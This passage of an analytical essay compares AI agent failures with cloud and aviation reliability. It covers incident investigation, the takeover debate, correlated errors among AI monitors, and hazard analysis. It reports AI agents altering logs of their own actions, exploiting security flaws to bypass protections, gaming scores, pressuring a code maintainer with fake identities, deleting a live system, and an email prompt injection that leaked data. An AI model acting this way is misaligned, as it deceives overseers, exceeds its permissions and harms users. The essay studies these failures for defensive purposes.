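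Much of this evidence exists only inside the companies. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include an agent's instructions, reasoning or use of tools. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose a framework for deciding what to collect, with three categories. System factors are parts of how developers built the agent, such as its training data, standing instructions or harness. Contextual factors are parts of the situation it faced, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent noticed information, understood it, chose what to do or carried out its choice. The term does not imply that an agent has a human mind.

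They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot that researchers discovered in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal private information without the user clicking on anything. Copilot's filters caught neither the instructions nor the leak, and the email was the contextual factor. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the model treated the instructions as the user's or identified them as someone else's and followed them anyway. The two problems need different fixes, and only the model's reasoning and the records of its actions could help show which one occurred.

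Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to name the exact version of the model and its tools. They also want developers to keep full records of an agent's inputs, outputs and reasoning, log the changes to each version, and give investigators access when an incident is serious. But privacy is a reason to keep fewer records. In 2025 Anthropic deleted most customers' data after 30 days, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store none of their data. Thirty days can be too short, since Anthropic did not find the break-in of January 2026 until August, and could find it then because it had kept its test records.

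The framework is a good checklist, and it encourages investigators to look for several factors instead of stopping at the first. Its main weakness is that it barely covers the organisation around the agent. At OpenAI, staff saw the agents' message board and let the tests continue, which doesn't fit well into any of the three categories. Investigators who used only this framework could explain the agents' behaviour thoroughly but miss the staff's response, which offers one of the most useful lessons.

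METR published a proposal a week after OpenAI's first disclosure. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep a systematic log of incidents and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It wants investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

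To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also thinks ablations would help. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though investigators could publish basic facts sooner if they did a narrower one.

METR's brief investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this proposal. According to the report as reposted by beSpacific (2026), the investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training, so the researchers could not trace the behaviour to its origins. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. Both companies still decided whether to give outside investigators access,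 and on what terms.

Investigators also need records they can trust. METR found that agents altered some records of their own actions in the July 2026 incident. A rerun that starts from a false record would simulate a situation that never happened. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as their most critical security systems, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

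## Where does the comparison with software infrastructure break down?

AI products run on cloud infrastructure, so they inherit its race conditions and overloads, and the usual remedies for these still work. But an AI model differs from a server in several ways, most of which make its failures harder to predict. One difference is that cloud engineers can usually trust a server's logs, because a server has no goals that falsifying them would serve.

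### What counts as a fault

In October 2025, AWS's directory entry for DynamoDB went empty, which was clearly a fault. A specification states what a program must do, so engineers can check the program's behaviour against it and write automatic tests.

Nobody has a complete specification for a language model. Developers can specify a narrow task, such as writing code that passes certain tests, but not what makes a good answer to every possible request. *AI Is Not Software* compares this to a video meeting. The program that carries the call is software, but the meeting isn't, and automatic tests generally can't show whether it went well. Flattery from a model, for example, is hard to test for because it can be a fault or good manners, depending on the conversation. Repairs are also harder to confirm than in ordinary software. An engineer who corrects a line of code can add a test that fails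 if the same fault returns. A developer who retrains a model can see that it behaves better on the test prompts, but a slightly different prompt may bring the old behaviour back.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, thinks people exaggerate this contrast. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he points out that nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows, which has tens of millions of lines of code and has evolved over decades. That is why people still find new security flaws in it, yet Microsoft can shape it and customers can use it. Large programs are indeed hard to understand, but when someone reports a flaw in Windows, engineers can usually find the lines responsible and agree that they are wrong.

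AI failures are less predictable than cloud failures because AI models lack a specification, and engineers can't test for a fault that nobody has defined. They can partly get around this by having the software around the model enforce rules. For example, it can block an agent from writing to a certain database, whatever the agent's reason for trying.

### Gaps that an agent looks for

When a server meets an error, it tries again, gives up or crashes. An agent may look for another way to finish its task.

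Suppose getting past a barrier takes five correct actions in a row, with 20 to choose from each time. Random actions would succeed about once in 3.2 million attempts. But if an agent can tell after each action whether it has made progress, it needs at most 20 tries per step, or 100 in all. Such an agent might find a gap in an afternoon that ordinary traffic would not hit for years.

*‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case found by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer noticed and refused. Human review is a good defence against faulty code, but a weaker one when the source of the code is also trying to persuade the reviewer.

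This difference makes it easier to predict that an agent will find a gap, although it is harder to predict which one it will use. Perrow's engineers could often ignore a combination of faults because it was improbable. With agents, engineers should ask whether the agent has a reason to search, such as an impossible task, and whether it is capable enough to succeed. Security engineers have long planned this way for human attackers, and they now have to treat their own company's tools with similar suspicion.

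### Colleagues and agents

Most large services automatically alert an on-call engineer when something breaks. Boris Tane argues that AI agents should respond first and call a person only when they are stuck, and he has started a company based on this idea. Lorin Hochstein replied to him in August 2026 in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*.

Hochstein thinks agents would often succeed. He cites Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, which holds that a controller must be more complex to handle more kinds of situations. A thermostat can respond to a cold room but not to a broken window. Agents are complex enough to handle many kinds of outages, at least in principle, but their complexity also makes their behavior hard for people to anticipate.

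People are complex too, but engineers can usually guess what a colleague would do, and a company would not keep an unpredictable employee for long. OpenAI's agents used undiscovered security flaws to get around the company's own protections and finish a task, which a team would think unreasonable if a colleague did it. Hochstein expects more capable models to be harder to anticipate, because their behaviour will become more complex without necessarily becoming more human.

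Employers don't filter agents as they filter employees. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu jokes that when an agent does something that would get a person fired immediately, he starts a thousand more. But an engineer who gets useful work from an agent most of the time does have a good reason to tolerate such behaviour.

Hochstein worries most about an outage that is too complicated for the agents. Tane expects them to call a person at that point, but Hochstein fears that they will first try to repair the service and make the outage worse. Engineers who join later would have to understand the original fault, everything the agents had changed, and what they were still doing. He can imagine engineers working against agents that keep attempting a failed repair.

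Much simpler machines have already behaved this way. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software reacting to a false sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, a set of slides by Woods (2025), summarises a study of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Automated systems sometimes overrode crews trying to recover. Sometimes one system compensated for another's fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was even harder to recover from. The automation could also hand control back to the crew late and abruptly. These cases show that Hochstein's scenario is realistic, though eighteen incidents chosen for study can't show how often automation helps.

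There is less evidence from cloud computing. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, four people told the Financial Times about a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding agent, make changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment. Amazon blamed human error in setting the access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It added that the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it.

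Both accounts may be true. The wrong permissions made the deletion possible, but a careful engineer with the same permissions would probably not have deleted a live system to change it. But Kiro seems to have started this outage rather than made an existing one worse. A senior employee also described engineers letting an agent resolve an issue by itself before an outage. That sounds closer to Hochstein's scenario, though little is known about the case.

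People make outages worse too. One of Hochstein's readers mentioned Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost over $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012, partly because its engineers' attempted repair spread the problem. Hochstein is probably right that agents are less predictable than colleagues. But to decide which should be on call, a company also needs to know how often each makes an outage worse, and he gives no figures. Another reader worried that agents would repeatedly restart a failing service, which would keep it running but hide the cause. This may be the more likely danger, because managers would see an excellent record while latent faults built up.

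### Right for a different world

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and a founder of resilience engineering, traces another difficulty to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned of literal-minded machines in 1950. As Woods explains it, such a machine can't detect whether its model matches the world it is actually in, so actions that are appropriate in the model may be harmful in the real world. Woods adds that such mistakes do more damage as people give machines more ability and authority.

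The Mars Polar Lander's software shut down the engines, which would have been the right action if the spacecraft had landed. Cloud services can also fail when an assumption in their design is false. AWS's support site, for example, was prepared for a subsystem that did not respond, but not for one that gave wrong answers. Engineers can list most of the assumptions in a conventional program, but an AI model also relies on assumptions it learned in training, which nobody has listed.

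Wiener's warning explains at most part of Claude Mythos 5's failure. The case seemed to fit the warning because publishing malicious software in a simulation would have harmed nobody. But in Anthropic's reruns, clearer signs that the internet was real changed what the model wrote about its target, not how often it went ahead. A machine that was only literal-minded should have changed course when its understanding of the situation changed.

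Engineers may be able to predict an agent's actions quite well if they know what it believes about its situation, and unlike a thermostat, an agent provides written reasoning that they can read for clues. But in unfamiliar conditions they are worse off than cloud engineers, because they don't know which of the agent's assumptions has stopped being true. Woods wants displays that show what automated systems will do next, so that people can spot a mismatch before it does harm, but he concedes that such displays exist only as custom-made examples, with no tools for building them on a large scale. He also wants tests of how well people and agents work together when something disrupts them.

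### Experience that goes stale

Engineers who have run the same database for ten years know a lot about how it fails. The database changes over those years, but usually in small steps. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model can differ from the old one in ways that nobody chose.

Suppose a model makes a certain serious mistake once in a million tasks. A company that gives it 2,000 tasks a day and replaces it after 150 days runs 300,000 tasks, so it has only a 26 percent chance of seeing the mistake. The next model may have different weaknesses. If ten such companies shared their reports, each would have a 95 percent chance of learning about the mistake. Sharing is therefore even more valuable for AI than for aviation, where an airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades.

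A good record can quickly become outdated, because a new model can have faults that its predecessor lacked. GPT-6 Astra, for example, underperformed on safety research, although GPT-5.6 Sol had not. New models can also lose old faults, so past operation is a poorer guide to an AI model's failures than to a cloud service's. What engineers learn about permissions, records and the rest of the harness stays useful for longer, because they can keep the harness when they change the model.

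### Failures that people survive

Cloud companies learned to run reliable services mostly by having outages and fixing what went wrong. After the Kiro outage, Amazon added numerous safeguards because it wanted to learn from the experience, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. Some damage is permanent even in ordinary computing. Vanlightly notes in *Remediation* that nobody can unread an email, and that corrupted data may have set off wrong trades before anyone notices. But people survive these failures and can still learn from them.

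Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this way of learning will fail for superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than every human at almost every mental task. They believe that if anyone built it with methods like today's, it would have goals nobody intended and would kill everyone in pursuit of them. They compare the problem to three kinds of engineering, as Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

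Engineers often discover a defect in a space probe only after launch, when the probe is out of reach. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction can grow faster than people can respond, and the margin for error is narrow. If each generation of neutrons is 1 percent larger than the last, the reaction is about 21,000 times stronger after 1,000 generations, but if each is 1 percent smaller, the reaction has practically stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a small change could likewise let a superintelligence break free very quickly. Computer security has to withstand every odd case that an intelligent attacker might find, and here the attacker could be the AI itself.

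The comparisons may even make AI look too easy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, points out in his review of the book that engineers can pay for another attempt after a failed Mars landing. Nuclear scientists also know exactly how fast neutrons must multiply for a reaction to run away, but nobody knows at what point an AI becomes immensely dangerous.

All three comparisons support the book's central argument about a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, so its developers can make mistakes and try again. After the gap, the AI would succeed at either if it tried, so the developers' methods must already work. The book's online supplement, quoted by a reader under Barak's post, compares this to trying out a colleague named Bob as mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. Bob may behave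 well in the town only because the townspeople can still overpower him. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, but only with strong theories, and they think AI research lacks these.

Barak replies that the book splits a gradual process into two stages. He argues that developers will give AI more responsibility in steps, so there will be many Bobs, and each would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other work. He thinks it much more likely that people will see increasingly large failures long before one could kill everyone. He also objects that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the reactors that worked or the crews that came home.

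In *More Was Possible*, a review in *Asterisk*, Collier argues that the book depends on AI improving in a sudden leap, an assumption it hardly tries to justify. She believes people will get more than one chance if progress is continuous. Kraus also doubts there will be a clean break, and suggests that each generation of AI could help make the next one safe. He adds that analogies can support either side. For example, nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while superintelligence would develop from fairly harmless chat assistants.

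Defenders of the book answer that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap. One wrote under Barak's post that you can observe your failures on one side of the gap, but on the other "failure kills the observer". In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, alignment researcher Max Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid discovered so late that people can try to deflect it only once. Earlier space missions would be useful practice, but they wouldn't allow a second attempt. Collier replied in the comments that she had never meant that gradual progress would certainly save us, only that there was a strong argument that it might.

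Harms is right that nobody can rehearse the decisive case, but this doesn't show that the first attempt will fail. The first passengers on a new airliner also rely on evidence from other aircraft, and that evidence is good because the designs are similar. The dispute is therefore about how much the first AI that could take over would resemble earlier ones. It would probably resemble them less than a new airliner resembles older ones, because models change faster and an AI that could succeed in a takeover might have a reason to attempt one, unlike its predecessors.

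Even a long series of successes would leave a substantial risk. If developers had built twenty models in a row without a serious alignment failure, Laplace's rule of succession would still put the chance of failure with the next one at 1 in 22, or about 4.5 percent, even if it did not differ in kind from the others. This is far below the near certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares claim, but far too high if failure would kill everyone. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 40 percent. He asked how anyone could be so confident that all present safety work would be insufficient, and favoured pursuing many partial measures at once, including ways to slow development.

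Events since the book appeared have given each side some support. The attack on Hugging Face was the sort of survivable failure that Barak expected to come first. But he also acknowledged that people might "explain away" such failures, and OpenAI's staff did roughly that when they let the tests continue in June. In the book's story of a takeover, intelligence agencies keep mistaking an AI's cyberattacks for the work of human hackers. Kraus found this implausible, but it is somewhat easier to believe now because, according to FAI, Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it.

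### Is the wrong goal a kind of complexity?

Nobody was trying to cause the accidents that Perrow studied. The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is trying to cause the outcome, which may make that outcome easier to predict. Adler explains their distinction between "hard calls" and "easy calls" with Stockfish, a chess program. You can predict that Stockfish will beat you even though you can't predict its moves. Their book treats the date and method of an AI takeover as hard calls and the outcome as an easy one.

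Perrow also thought that people could foresee that an accident would happen without knowing which one. But small faults in a power plant can lead to almost any outcome, usually a harmless one, whereas Stockfish chooses every move to win. If engineers had known that OpenAI's agents would do nearly anything for a high score, they could have listed the likely targets, beginning with the answers and the scoring program. An agent's pursuit of a goal also limits how well Perrow's remedies work. Slack gives people time to respond, but an agent, unlike a reactor, still has a reason to look for another route to its goal.

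This predictability depends on knowing the goal. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves argue that training can produce strange goals, much as evolution gave people a hard-to-predict liking for ice cream. They call the outcome easy to predict because they think almost any strange goal would give a superintelligence a reason to get rid of humanity. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no record like Stockfish's can support their argument.

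Collier points out that the misbehaviour seen so far has happened for understandable reasons. Chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps them using the product. This suggests looking at what training rewards and asking how a model could get the reward without doing the work. That won't find every wrong goal, but it would have been a good way for OpenAI to start.

Some people object to describing these failures in terms of an AI's intentions. Ahmed quotes Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, who thinks phrases such as "going rogue" make AI harder to control, and that Anthropic's agents only did what people had told them to do. Seth is partly right, because Anthropic had told Claude to attack a fictional company, but nobody had told it to continue after it recognised that a system was real.

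Complexity still helps to explain how an agent acquires a wrong goal, because many rewards interact in training in ways that nobody planned. It also helps to explain how the agent gets the opportunity to act, as when hundreds of supposedly separate sandboxes share one service. But once an agent consistently pursues the wrong goal, its failures no longer depend on unlucky combinations, and its error incoherence would be low on tasks that reveal the goal. Developers can then provoke the failure deliberately by giving the agent an impossible task and a forbidden shortcut, as long as the agent doesn't recognise the test and behave better. They don't need to know in advance which faults to combine, as engineers would have needed to know to stage the accident at Three Mile Island.

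## Do backups and layers of defence work when they are AI models?

AI developers rarely trust a single safeguard. They prefer defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can fail without causing a disaster. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both endorsed this approach, and an international panel of experts endorsed it in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The second layer is often another AI model that checks the first model. This second model adds less protection if the two tend to fail on the same occasions.

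### Holes that line up

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, compared a system's protections to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that protection fails. A danger that gets through one slice usually meets solid cheese in the next, so an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

Suppose an AI agent's actions pass through three checks, and each check misses 1 percent of the dangerous ones. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss one dangerous action in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But suppose a tenth of each check's misses have one shared cause, such as a trick that fools all three. That cause alone lets through one dangerous action in a thousand. Testing each check separately would give a miss rate of 1 percent in both cases, so it wouldn't reveal that the second set of checks lets through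 a thousand times as many dangerous actions.

Engineers who assess nuclear plants allow for such common-cause failures with a number called the beta factor, or β. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also disables the backups. If each of n components fails with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that all the checks fail from a shared cause, and the second is the chance that they all fail by coincidence. In the example, p is 0.01, β is 0.1 and n is 3, so the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than a millionth. A fourth check would shrink only the second term. Even the third adds little, since two checks would let through 1.08 dangerous actions in a thousand and three let through about 1. Reducing β to 0.01 would help far more, cutting the rate to about one in 10,000. Few people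 do this calculation for AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers without working out what each one is worth.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) objects that the Swiss cheese model treats failure as random, whereas later safety research looks at how a system's structure creates risk. This is a fair criticism of multiplying the layers' failure rates together, but the image of holes lining up applies just as well when they line up for a reason, such as an agent that keeps looking for a way through.

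### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Backups work well for hardware because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that backups may not work as well for software, whose faults come from its design. A copy of a program has the same faults as the original. In the 1970s computer scientists therefore proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer.

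Backup programs written by separate teams help only if the teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, which they thought represented about twenty years of use, and checked the results against a program that had already been through several million tests.

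Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs if the failures had been independent. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults appeared at both universities. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but some students remembered only one of these cases. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in close cases. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts had been hardest, the students' answers were surprisingly similar. People who work separately can still make the same mistakes because they find the same parts of a problem difficult.

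Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They thought the programming was casual and the testing inadequate, and said their own experiments had produced different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiments had never tested for independence, and that the UCLA programs with reported failure rates were much less reliable than those written by the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment. They could also point to a replication by a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics. It tested 20 programs from a four-university project and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

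In Knight and Leveson's data, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Voting therefore made the software much more reliable, though not nearly as reliable as the theory predicted, and Knight and Leveson had never concluded that it was useless. The difference matters most for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such high levels of reliability.

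Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and 48 of them passed the entry tests.

| | Students (1986) | AI agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
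| Number expected if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures per million, one version | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but voting helped them less. More than half of all their failures came from one bad program, which any two sound ones could outvote. Many of the other faulty programs failed on the same inputs as each other, so the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues still recommend the method, because AI has made extra versions cheap to produce. That seems right for ordinary software, where a threefold improvement is worth the small extra cost.

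### Models that make the same mistakes

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems for *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). A majority vote among five versions of a program raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the improvement expected if the versions had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, that share fell to 24 percent. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, where people most need a backup.

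Models also share mistakes outside programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had more options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes. More accurate models did too, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

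Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They measured similarity as

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracy, if their mistakes were unrelated. If two models would agree on 60 percent of questions by chance and actually agree on 80 percent, they exceed chance by 20 points out of a possible 40, so their similarity is 0.5. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

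Faulty tests may explain some of this pattern. If an answer key is wrong, accurate models will all give the right answer and be marked as making the same mistake. Such questions also make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors than of a bad one's. But faulty tests probably don't explain the whole pattern, since the programming experiments checked results by running the code and still found heavy overlap. Newer models also make correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found them even between two different kinds of AI judge, and they persisted in each vendor's more expensive models.

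### When one model checks another

A model is poorly suited to checking another that makes the same mistakes, because it will accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84, and some of this effect remained after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being graded. For example, one Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

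Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. A standard formula converts k judges, whose errors have an average correlation of r, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if they had been independent. A judgement counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 people about how two sentences were related. People often differ on such questions, so some of the errors are debatable. But on another test, with definite answers, the panel was still worth only two independent votes.

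The most useful evidence on agents comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which compared AI judges with a list of 174 rules that block an action if its text matches a dangerous pattern. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, two judges each missed 10.5 percent. If their errors had been independent, 1.1 percent of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2 percent did. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent, more than either judge, but only 1.3 percent got past both the rules and one of the judges, almost exactly what independent errors would produce.

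A company choosing a second safeguard should therefore test how many dangerous actions get past both safeguards, instead of buying the one that scores best alone. Suppose the first check misses 10 of every 1,000 dangerous actions. A similar AI model that also misses 10, including 5 of the same ones, would leave about 5. A crude rule that misses 100, but independently of the first check, would leave about 1. Yang found that adding rules for cloud services cut the rule list's misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three AI judges had let through.

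Shared weaknesses are most dangerous when similar models do every job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if similar models write, defend and test a piece of software, no later stage will catch a blind spot from the first. Dung and Mai raise the same concern about alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. They compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques would fail together. Their analysis is theoretical, but their advice follows from how the probabilities of failure combine. They say researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others to a more reliable one that fails whenever the others do. Safeguards also have to be turned on, and OpenAI's monitors were not in July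 2026.

Many products can also share one model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious AI failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one company has a failure each day, and its customers can switch to another. If the failures all come from one fault in a shared model, all 1,000 companies fail together about once every three years. The average number of failures is the same, but customers have no working alternative when every company fails at once.

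Using different models reduces this risk only partly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had chosen applicants at random. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because every employer should reject an unsuitable applicant. Still, it shows that 20 employers with different models give an applicant far fewer than 20 independent chances.

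### People as a layer

People are valuable as a check on models because they tend to make different mistakes. Kohli estimated that ten human judges were equivalent to four to six independent votes, although people had also supplied the answer key. But automation tends to make people worse at checking its output.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. An operator who mostly watches a machine loses the skill to run it by hand, but has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest. People also can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the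 most spending on operator training.

Someone who approves an AI agent's actions is in much the same position. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a reviewer sees 200 a day, a dangerous one will come up about every 50 working days, after the reviewer has approved thousands of harmless ones. A company could mix in fake dangerous requests to keep reviewers in practice and measure how many they miss. It should also show reviewers the action itself. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary can be misled by whatever misled the agent, as the operators at Three Mile Island were by a light that wrongly showed a valve was closed.

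The eighteen aviation incidents and accidents in Woods's slides come from a study by Rayo and colleagues (2025), who traced how automation had helped or hindered the crews. Some automatic safeguards failed to detect a fault, which delayed or misled the pilots trying to find it. Others raised false alerts that led crews to do the wrong thing. One automated system could also hide that another was malfunctioning. Still, the crews were central to dealing with these problems, often by changing which automated systems were running, an option that an AI operator who can only approve or refuse does not have.

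In an MIT thesis, Perez Gago (2025) studied accident investigators' reports on how pilots responded to failures from 2000 to 2024. Responses had improved for relatively simple systems, but gaps remained for systems with many interacting functions. Better training and displays can evidently help, at least when the system is simple enough to understand.

### Do safeguards make accidents more likely?

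Rayo and colleagues studied cockpits and found support for Perrow's argument that safeguards add interactions. They found that complexity could hide connections between systems so well that backups behaved like a single point of failure. Cloud services have similar hidden dependencies. Knight and Leveson noted that even in hardware, redundancy can make a system less reliable overall because it adds components that can fail.

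But some safeguards add very little complexity. The containment building at Three Mile Island held regardless of which valve had stuck, and it needed no signal from the reactor. Swedish railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if the programs disagreed, the lights turned red. The railway didn't need to work out which program was right, because a stopped train is usually safe.

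Perrow's argument therefore applies best to safeguards that take information from the system they protect and act on it in complicated ways, such as an AI monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and can change its permissions. It applies less well to simple safeguards, such as leaving out a network connection. Yang's rules are close to this simple kind, since they read only the text of an action and take nothing from any model.

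Simple barriers also have weaknesses. On unfamiliar cases, Yang's rules missed 53 percent of the actions they should have blocked, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. A rule that permits a short list of actions and blocks everything else is harder to get around, but it also blocks much of the agent's useful work.

False alarms add up too. If three checks each wrongly stop 1 percent of harmless actions, an agent that takes 40 steps has a 70 percent chance of at least one needless stop. People who see that many false alarms will start approving flagged actions without looking, or ask someone to turn the checks off.

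## What does hazard analysis offer for AI systems?

In hazard analysis, engineers try to work out, before anything goes wrong, what a safeguard has to prevent. They need to know this to judge whether the safeguard is worth its false alarms. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to a loss if conditions are unfavourable, such as people working near an unguarded roof edge. Older methods identify parts that could break. A newer one suits AI agents better because it identifies actions that could be unsafe even if every part works.

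### Looking for broken parts

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and traces it back to its possible causes. A hospital, for example, loses all power only if the grid and the backup generator both fail. The generator fails if it won't start or if it has no fuel. Engineers draw these conditions as branches that meet at "and" and "or" junctions, then estimate the probability of the condition at the tip of each branch. If the grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the generator has a 1 in 100 chance of not starting and a 1 in 100 chance of having no fuel, the generator will fail about 2 percent of the time. The hospital then loses all power on about one day in 50,000, provided no shared cause, such as a flood, disables both supplies.

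Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from each part to the harm it could do. Engineers list what every part or step has to do and each way it could fail. As *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) explains, the engineers then score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe its effect is, how likely it is and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to get the failure's priority. This needs some care, because a nuisance can rank above a deadly failure. A deadly failure with scores of 10, 1 and 5 gets 50, while a nuisance with scores of 3, 5 and 5 gets 75.

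Both methods work poorly when nothing breaks and the harm comes from an interaction. The Mars Polar Lander was lost even though its software met its specification, so an engineer listing ways for the software to fail might well have missed the false landing signal. A fault tree can include such an interaction only if somebody has already thought of it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using either method to study AI agents working inside the companies that develop them. They add that a fault tree assumes a clear triggering event, but people may lose control of an AI system gradually.

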